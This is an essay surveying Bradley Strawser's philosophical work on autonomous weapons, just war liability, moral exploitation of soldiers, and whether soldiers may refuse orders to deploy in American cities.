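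They reply that people build cars for peaceful purposes, and that cars would rarely face life-and-death decisions, whereas weapons would make them all the time. If that distinction fails, they are willing to accept that any AI that makes morally serious decisions should have to meet "a high bar", and that perhaps none can.

Dombrovszki accuses philosophers of a double standard about autonomous weapons and autonomous cars. He thinks Purves and colleagues notice it but do not escape it. He argues that combatants are legitimate targets, so a comparison of weapons with cars should count only accidental civilian deaths, and that the two differ only slightly in this respect. Strawser has a good answer. As a revisionist, he does not accept that all combatants are legitimate targets. Even if they were, his objection would still apply, because it covers every decision to kill, including those where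 the target is liable to be killed.

Dombrovszki does better when he asks how many lethal decisions a machine may make before the objection applies. The authors have no obvious place to draw that line, but they may not need one. If each such decision counts somewhat against using the machine, the objection to a car that makes one in its lifetime is weak, and the many lives saved could outweigh it. This would answer the charge of a double standard, although defenders of autonomous weapons could use the same kind of weighing.

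### What could outweigh the objection

The authors accept that kind of weighing. In their notes, they say they are not arguing for an absolute prohibition, and they call the objection a strong pro tanto reason against letting machines make life-or-death decisions. Other considerations could outweigh it, for instance if the machines were significantly better than human soldiers because they made fewer mistakes. The objection is in-principle only in the sense that the reason always remains, even when it is outweighed.

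An ordinary landmine kills whoever steps on it. An autonomous mine that could recognise civilians would spare many of them, but it would choose whom to kill without acting for the right reasons. The authors concede that their argument counts against the autonomous mine but not the ordinary one. They still regard the autonomous mine's ability to spare civilians as a moral improvement, and leave open whether this outweighs their objection.

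Danaher imagines a human soldier with sound moral judgement who picks the wrong target 20 per cent of the time, because he is slow and misreads the facts, and a machine that cannot act on moral reasons but picks the wrong target only 5 per cent of the time. It is hard to believe that the soldier's better motives could make up for the extra mistakes, and the authors' position does not commit them to that claim.

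Some critics overlook that the right-reasons objection gives only a reason against using these machines, which other reasons can outweigh. Madock imagines a war that two countries agree to fight entirely with robots, in a zone without people, so that nobody gets hurt. He argues that the objection must be false because it would forbid this war, which must be permissible. But the objection does not forbid the war by itself, and saving every soldier's life would be a very strong reason to allow it. The objection may not even apply, because robots that destroy only other robots make no decisions about human life.

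The limit also makes the argument less useful to people campaigning for a ban, which would have to cover weapons that performed much better than soldiers. The authors accept that using such weapons could be right.

### The principle of unnecessary risk again

More awkwardly for Strawser, the authors quote his 2010 principle of unnecessary risk in the notes and admit that there is "clearly an analogous argument" for a duty to deploy fully autonomous weapons. They call the arguments for deployment "compelling" but leave a fuller discussion for elsewhere. They also predict that armies will find the weapons irresistible because of the lower risk to soldiers and the greater accuracy.

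In 2010, Strawser thought the principled objections to such weapons were strong enough to override his principle. The two positions are consistent, because the principle applies only when other things are equal and the right-reasons objection is pro tanto. A commander could have one reason to send the machine and another not to, and neither paper gives much help in weighing these reasons. Readers can easily take the principle further than Strawser did. In IEET's *The Ethics of A.I. on the Battlefield Are Less Clear-Cut* (2016), a commentator recalls his drone paper as arguing that deploying "autonomous drones" is morally required.

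The philosopher Erich Riesen argues that anyone who accepts Strawser's argument for drones should also support developing autonomous weapons, and using them if they can follow the laws of war as reliably as weapons under human control. He makes this argument in *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a 2022 post on the American Philosophical Association's blog.

Riesen recognizes that the original principle may not be enough to justify autonomous weapons. A pilot in Nevada is already about as safe as a pilot can be, so making the drone autonomous would save few lives on the pilot's side. (The principle would have more force where an enemy can jam the link between pilot and drone, or where the alternative is sending infantry.) He therefore extends the principle to forbid unnecessary psychological and moral risk as well. If fewer people made lethal decisions, there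 would be less trauma and guilt, and responsibility for mistakes would move from young soldiers to companies, senior officers and the bodies that set the rules.

Riesen imagines a drone strike that will kill three civilians to show that spreading blame is good in itself. Either one commander decides or an eleven-member panel votes, and both would make the same wrong decision. Riesen prefers the panel. He compares blame to pain and says it is better for a hundred people to feel one unit of pain each than for one person to feel a hundred.

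The extension to psychological harm is reasonable, and the earlier point about moral injury supports it. The argument about blame is much weaker. Blame is unpleasant, but the prospect of it also makes people careful. Riesen says that sharing out responsibility will not affect how the machine behaves, but it could affect the engineers who test the machine and the officers who release it.

The 2015 paper had already considered the psychological benefit in its notes. It accepts that neither a sociopath nor a machine would suffer from making hard moral choices, but denies that this alone makes either preferable. It argues that society should instead take more care to recruit soldiers who can make such choices. This is reasonable advice about recruitment, but good soldiers can suffer from these decisions too. Riesen's case for continuing research therefore still holds, although his case for a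 duty to deploy the weapons depends on whether they are reliable enough, which he treats as an open question.

### His co-authors' later argument and his own position

Purves and Jenkins later developed a different objection with Skerker, in the paper on the moral equality of combatants. They suggest that soldiers give up their right not to be attacked, but only with respect to other agents who can understand the value of human life. A robot cannot understand it, because it has no projects of its own and no sense that it will die. A soldier therefore cannot pass the permission to kill on to a robot, and an army that uses one breaks the "martial contract" between combatants and disrespects its targets.

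Strawser did not write this paper, and its argument is hard to reconcile with his other work. It assumes that soldiers on both sides have an equal permission to kill each other, which revisionists deny. For a revisionist, the invader has no such permission to pass on, and the defender has not agreed to be a target. Skerker and colleagues do not try to convince revisionists. They offer the contract mainly to explain why many people find the weapons grotesque, and it could explain this even if the moral equality of combatants is a mistake.

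Strawser does not appear to have commented publicly on AI since 2023. His Naval Postgraduate School profile lists the ethics of new and emerging technology as an area of expertise but does not state a position on autonomous weapons. The 2015 paper, which raises a strong but defeasible objection to them, is still his fullest statement on the subject.

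## Books, collaborators and the moral position of soldiers

The books Strawser has written, alone or with the philosopher Michael Robillard, are mainly about whom a soldier may kill and what a country may ask of its soldiers. His Naval Postgraduate School faculty page lists nine books, most of them edited collections.

| Title | Year | Publisher | With | Role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Killing by Remote Control* | 2013 | Oxford University Press | None | Edited |
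| *Military Ethics and Emerging Technologies* | 2014 | Routledge | Timothy J. Demy, George R. Lucas | Edited |
| *Opposing Perspectives on the Drone Debate* | 2014 | Palgrave Macmillan | None listed | Not stated |
| *Killing bin Laden* | 2014 | Palgrave Macmillan | None | Wrote |
| *Responsibilities to Protect* | 2015 | Martinus Nijhoff | David Whetham | Edited |
| *Binary Bullets* | 2016 | Oxford University Press | Fritz Allhoff, Adam Henschke | Edited |
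| *Who Should Die?* | 2017 | Oxford University Press | Ryan Jenkins, Michael Robillard | Edited |
| *Outsourcing Duty* | 2022 | Oxford University Press | Michael Robillard | Wrote |
| *The Bounds of Defense* | 2023 | Oxford University Press | None | Wrote |

The faculty page dates Strawser's *Killing by Remote Control* to May 2012, which seems to be a mistake. The library record gives 2013, as does *Jeff McMahan*, a University of Oxford web page listing McMahan's publications. The heading of McMahan's *Foreword to Killing by Remote Control* gives 2012, so perhaps the publisher had planned the book for that year. *Who Should Die?* came out in November 2017 with a 2018 copyright date, and citations of it vary.

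Strawser edited *Killing by Remote Control* (2013) and wrote its introduction. McMahan wrote only the foreword, though one bookseller lists him as the author. McMahan also wrote the postscript to *Who Should Die?*

### The edited books

Strawser told the Naval Postgraduate School's news service that he wanted *Killing by Remote Control*, which he edited, to frame the big moral questions about drones in general. He did not expect it to solve them, and he did not want another book about American policy. Its eleven chapters include one on whether remote fighting leaves any room for martial virtue and another on using robots to protect people in humanitarian interventions. Stephen Kershnar called his chapter "Autonomous Weapons Pose No Moral Problem", which is close to the opposite of Strawser's view. Robert Sparrow, a critic of autonomous weapons, also contributed. Drone Wars UK pointed out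 in its review that most of the contributors came from a military perspective, as former officers or as teachers at military institutions.

In his foreword, McMahan partly agrees with Strawser, whom the Guardian had quoted in 2012 as saying of drones, "It's all upside. There's no downside." McMahan thinks weapons that keep their operators safe are unambiguously good in the hands of people fighting a just war. But nobody can confine the weapons to those people, and he warns that they may also make aggressors less afraid to attack.

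The legal scholar Paul Kahn, like the Air Force pilot M. Shane Riza, holds that soldiers may kill each other only because each side puts the other at risk. McMahan replies that this would rule out sending troops to stop a massacre of defenceless people, with or without drones. The troops would be under no threat until somebody attacked them, so the killers could take away their right to shoot by ignoring them.

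Revisionists hope to prevent unjust wars by convincing soldiers that it is wrong to fight in them. McMahan's main worry about autonomous weapons is that a government with enough of them could go to war even if its soldiers refused to fight on moral grounds. Strawser, Purves and Jenkins later published a different worry.

*Binary Bullets* (2016), the second of the three main collections, was edited by Allhoff, Henschke and Strawser. It has twelve original essays on cyberwar and a foreword by John Arquilla, who had chaired Strawser's department. The contributors ask whether a hostile act in a computer network can be an act of war, and whether just war theory can handle it. Jenkins wrote a chapter on cyberwar as "ideal war". Squadron Leader Eoin Sands, who reviewed the book for the Royal Air Force, thought it was for military ethicists interested in cyber rather than cyber specialists interested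 in ethics.

*Who Should Die?* (2017), edited by Strawser, Jenkins and Robillard, collects ten essays on who is liable to attack in war and related questions, such as whether states should let soldiers opt out of particular wars. It includes Susanne Burri's chapter on killer robots, which rejects part of the argument that Strawser and Jenkins made in 2015. In a 2017 article (abstract on PhilPeople), Robillard contends that their argument is flawed and that autonomous weapons are not morally problematic in principle.

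### What a soldier could have known

Strawser states his position on McMahan's theory most clearly in *Walking the Tightrope of Just War* (2011), an article in the journal *Analysis*. In it he defends McMahan against a dilemma that the philosopher Seth Lazar set out in *The Responsibility Dilemma for Killing in War* (2010).

McMahan says that people become liable to attack by being responsible for an unjust threat. But many soldiers in an unjust war contribute very little to it. If a small contribution is enough to make them liable, civilians who vote for the war and pay taxes towards it seem liable too. If it is not enough, many of the soldiers are not liable either, and the country they have invaded can hardly defend itself. Lazar adds that the defenders would have to know a great deal about each enemy, including his personal history and why he decided to fight.

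Strawser replies that this standard would also rule out ordinary self-defence. If a stranger runs at you with a knife, you do not know his life story, and he may have an excuse you cannot see, but you have enough evidence to defend yourself. A Polish soldier facing the German army needed to know only one more thing, that his side's cause was just, and an unprovoked invasion was good evidence of that. Civilians are different because they contribute indirectly and can usually foresee that their contributions will be negligible. The defenders could also rarely tell that killing a particular civilian was necessary.

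That answers Lazar's point about knowledge better than his point about small contributions. McMahan's *Who is Morally Liable to be Killed in War* (2011), published alongside Strawser's article, better addresses the second point. He argues that almost everyone who goes armed into a war zone would kill if it came to that, so even a soldier who never fires has, unlike a taxpayer, put innocent people at serious risk.

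McMahan described Strawser's article as "covering fire", but the two disagree about whether people who act on mistaken beliefs can be liable. Suppose a government fakes convincing proof that its neighbour is about to attack, and a conscript joins the invasion believing it. His fighting is wrong given the facts (what philosophers call the fact-relative sense) but not given the evidence he has (the evidence-relative sense). McMahan holds that a person who was mistaken only about the facts can still be liable, while Strawser favours the view that someone who acts permissibly on the available evidence cannot be.

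McMahan did move closer to Strawser's position. *Killing in War* had implied that a defender who shoots a harmless enemy soldier, reasonably thinking him dangerous, becomes liable to be attacked. In his reply, McMahan called this false and said that his account needed revision, but his reason differed from Strawser's. He compared the harmless soldier to a practical joker who pretends to be about to murder someone. The joker is mostly to blame if his intended victim draws a gun, and a man who wears an invader's uniform in a war zone is likewise mostly to blame if a defender shoots at him.

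Strawser's view is more lenient toward the deceived conscript, but it creates a problem for the people the conscript is invading. If he is not liable to be killed, they cannot use liability to justify killing him. If they reasonably believe that he is liable, they may shoot at him and he may shoot at them, each acting permissibly on the evidence. That looks much like the equality between soldiers that revisionists set out to deny. It also means that a dictator can make his soldiers less liable by deceiving them more effectively. McMahan can answer that soldiers know they may have to kill, so they must try hard to find out whether their war is just, and few of them will then be fully deceived.

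Strawser proposes handling such cases by dividing enemy combatants into first, second and third degrees, and enemy civilians into similar degrees, with separate rules of engagement for each group. A group's degree would depend on how liable its members appeared to be after the just side had made every reasonable effort to find out. The scheme is meant for people who fit badly into the usual categories of combatant and civilian, such as a military lawyer who spends the war trying to prevent her own side's crimes, or a civilian who picks targets in a command centre.

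Strawser cited Afghanistan as a sign that armies could make such distinctions, since NATO was killing al-Qaeda members there with drones but treating Taliban fighters more cautiously. He admitted that NATO's reasons were practical. It is much harder to find out what a particular regiment has been told about the war and then fight it differently from the regiment next to it. Strawser accepted that this would demand enormous self-control. He also accepted that a country should not go to war if it cannot win while fighting justly, though an invaded country would find this hard to accept.

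Strawser kept the central idea twelve years later in *The Bounds of Defense*, where he bases permissible defensive harm on individual rights and judges people's responsibility relative to the evidence available to them. He starts with when one person may kill to defend another, then asks how that permission can extend to whole groups. He also considers whether an account of war that respects rights could work in practice.

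*Killing bin Laden* applies the theory to the American raid of 2011. According to its abstract on PhilPeople, Strawser rejects the usual justifications for the raid and defends the killing as defensive harm on behalf of innocent people. He argues that bin Laden was liable to such harm because he was responsible for a collection of unjust threats. Since liability covers only necessary harm, it matters a great deal on this view whether the raiders could have captured him.

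### Moral exploitation

If soldiers can wrong the people they kill by fighting in an unjust war, a recruit risks becoming responsible for unjustified killings in a war that other people chose, as well as being killed or injured himself. Revisionism therefore makes it more pressing to ask who takes that risk.

Robillard and Strawser take up this question in *Outsourcing Duty* (2022), which followed their 2016 article. Robillard is a veteran too, a former Army Ranger who served in Iraq. They begin with ordinary exploitation, which is taking unfair advantage of someone's vulnerability. An employer who pays a desperate worker very little may exploit him even though the worker agreed to the job and is better off with it. Their own concept, moral exploitation, applies the same idea to moral burdens. A soldier at a checkpoint who has seconds to decide whether an approaching car carries a bomb bears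 such a burden, and most of the citizens he serves will never face a decision like it.

The book then argues that American recruits are vulnerable, using figures on age, race, sex, class, region and family background. According to the summary in *Soldiers of Burden*, an otherwise critical review in *Chronicles*, rural, working-class and Southern men and members of military families are overrepresented, and many recruits sign up around the time they leave school. Everyone else is then free not to think about the country's wars. The book blames governments of both parties for taking advantage of this, citing the false claims about Iraqi weapons under President Bush and the targeted killings under President Obama.

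They also consider the reply that soldiers nobly volunteer for more than duty requires. They argue that citizens have some duty to their country, because of a kind of contract with it and because of what they have inherited from it. If so, the burden was already partly everyone's, and thanking soldiers for taking it on does not settle what other citizens owe.

One chapter considers three remedies: changing recruitment and military pay, giving veterans more official say over wars and foreign policy, and returning to an army of citizen-soldiers. According to its abstract on PhilPeople, the authors argue for the citizen-soldier model, so that more of the public has "skin in the game". They avoid an explicit position on universal service, according to Chronicles, but Robillard later argued for mandatory military service in a 2023 article.

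Oberdiek (2023), reviewing *Outsourcing Duty* in *Choice*, called the book a careful conceptual and moral analysis and highly recommended it. The reviewer in *Chronicles* found the idea of moral exploitation "tremendously clarifying" but thought the authors too trusting of democracy, since the average citizen knows little about war. The reviewer also doubted that universal service was feasible, because many Americans are unfit to serve and nearly 60 per cent of those under 30 reject even a year of compulsory national service.

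The reviewer also consulted two friends who were veterans. One objected that calling soldiers exploited turns them into victims and denies that they chose to enlist. The authors can answer this, because a person can freely accept an exploitative offer. The friends' other objection is stronger. Under universal service, some people would paint buildings at home while others risked their lives abroad, and the moral burdens of those jobs are nowhere near equal.

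Conscription raises a further difficulty. Moral exploitation is wrong partly because it falls on people who are poorly placed to refuse, and a conscript is worse placed to refuse than a volunteer. The authors could reply that a draft is fair if it falls on everybody, and that voters would start fewer wars if their own children might have to fight. The case for a draft depends heavily on that second claim, which is a forecast.

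In the book, Robillard and Strawser also return to the worry that technology makes war too easy to wage. They imagine a future in which idle civilians use joysticks to steer "bio-enhanced, body-cammed Super Spartans." Strawser had earlier defended drones because they spare soldiers physical danger, but here he worries about what happens to a public that runs no risk.

### Orders to deploy at home

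In the interview about *Killing by Remote Control*, Strawser said that the old attitude of not questioning orders was going away, and that he was glad of it. He addressed a specific case in June 2020, when President Trump was considering sending federal troops into American cities after protests over the police killing of George Floyd. He and Marcus Hedahl, a fellow former officer and professor of military ethics, wrote *Why soldiers might disobey the president's orders to occupy US cities* (2020) for the news and analysis site The Conversation.

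Soldiers have no duty to obey illegal orders, and sometimes the law requires them to refuse. But in 2020, an order to use troops to quell unrest at home might have been legal, because the Insurrection Act of 1807 arguably allows it. Hedahl and Strawser argue that legality does not settle whether soldiers should obey. Soldiers swear an oath to the Constitution, and the founders put the military under civilian control partly because they feared an army loyal to one leader, or one that leaders could use to oppress citizens. A soldier who refused to be used in that way might be respecting the reasons for civilian control.

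They caution that a soldier's doubt about whether an order is constitutional is not enough to justify disobedience, because that judgement usually belongs higher up. They add that refusal would look partisan to the president's supporters and damage trust in the military. But they think that troops facing peaceful protesters would look partisan too, so soldiers might have to ask which choice would do more harm. The article ends by asking military readers what they would do, without telling them that they have a duty to disobey.

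Hedahl and Strawser returned to the subject shortly before the 2024 election, after Trump suggested using the National Guard or the military against "the enemy from within". In *Threatening ‘The Enemy Within’ With Force* (2024), they add that the motive behind an order can matter as much as its content. The military stays out of politics on the understanding that politicians will not use it for partisan ends, and an order given for those ends breaks that understanding. Generals and cabinet members had resisted in 2020, but Hedahl and Strawser expected the decision whether to obey to fall on more junior people this time, because Trump wanted officials who would follow orders without question.

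Another article on the same site, *Why soldiers can't claim conscientious objection if ordered to suppress protests*, gives the main opposing argument, that the rule of obedience applies whatever a soldier believes. If troops could refuse orders they thought improper, soldiers who opposed desegregation could have refused when President Eisenhower sent them to enforce it. This is a point about law, and Hedahl and Strawser can accept that a soldier who is right to refuse may still go to prison. But the example is also a problem for their moral argument, because a segregationist soldier could have sincerely believed that Eisenhower's motive was partisan. They have to reply that such a soldier would have been mistaken, but they give soldiers little help in recognizing their own mistakes.

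It is also in tension with *Outsourcing Duty*. A lieutenant who must decide whether a president's order is a partisan abuse, and who could be jailed if she refuses it, bears the kind of burden that, according to the book, society unloads on soldiers. Hedahl and Strawser seem aware of this, since they close the 2024 article by saying that service members may soon need much more from the public than thanks and applause at sporting events.

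The question has since become practical. National Guard troops were in Washington in August 2025 when Carpenter and Santoso (2025) published *Most troops understand duty to disobey illegal orders*. By February 2026, Opinio Juris' *Reforming Military Obedience* (2026) was discussing deployments in American cities, lethal strikes on boats in the Caribbean and the seizure of Venezuela's president. Knowing that one must disobey illegal orders does not help much with the case Hedahl and Strawser had in mind, where an order is legal but wrong. The law professor Joshua Braver takes up that case in a recent paper on the Army. According to WisBlawg's *Joshua Braver Examines When Military Officers Should Disobey Orders* (2026), his paper also began with the events of summer 2020.
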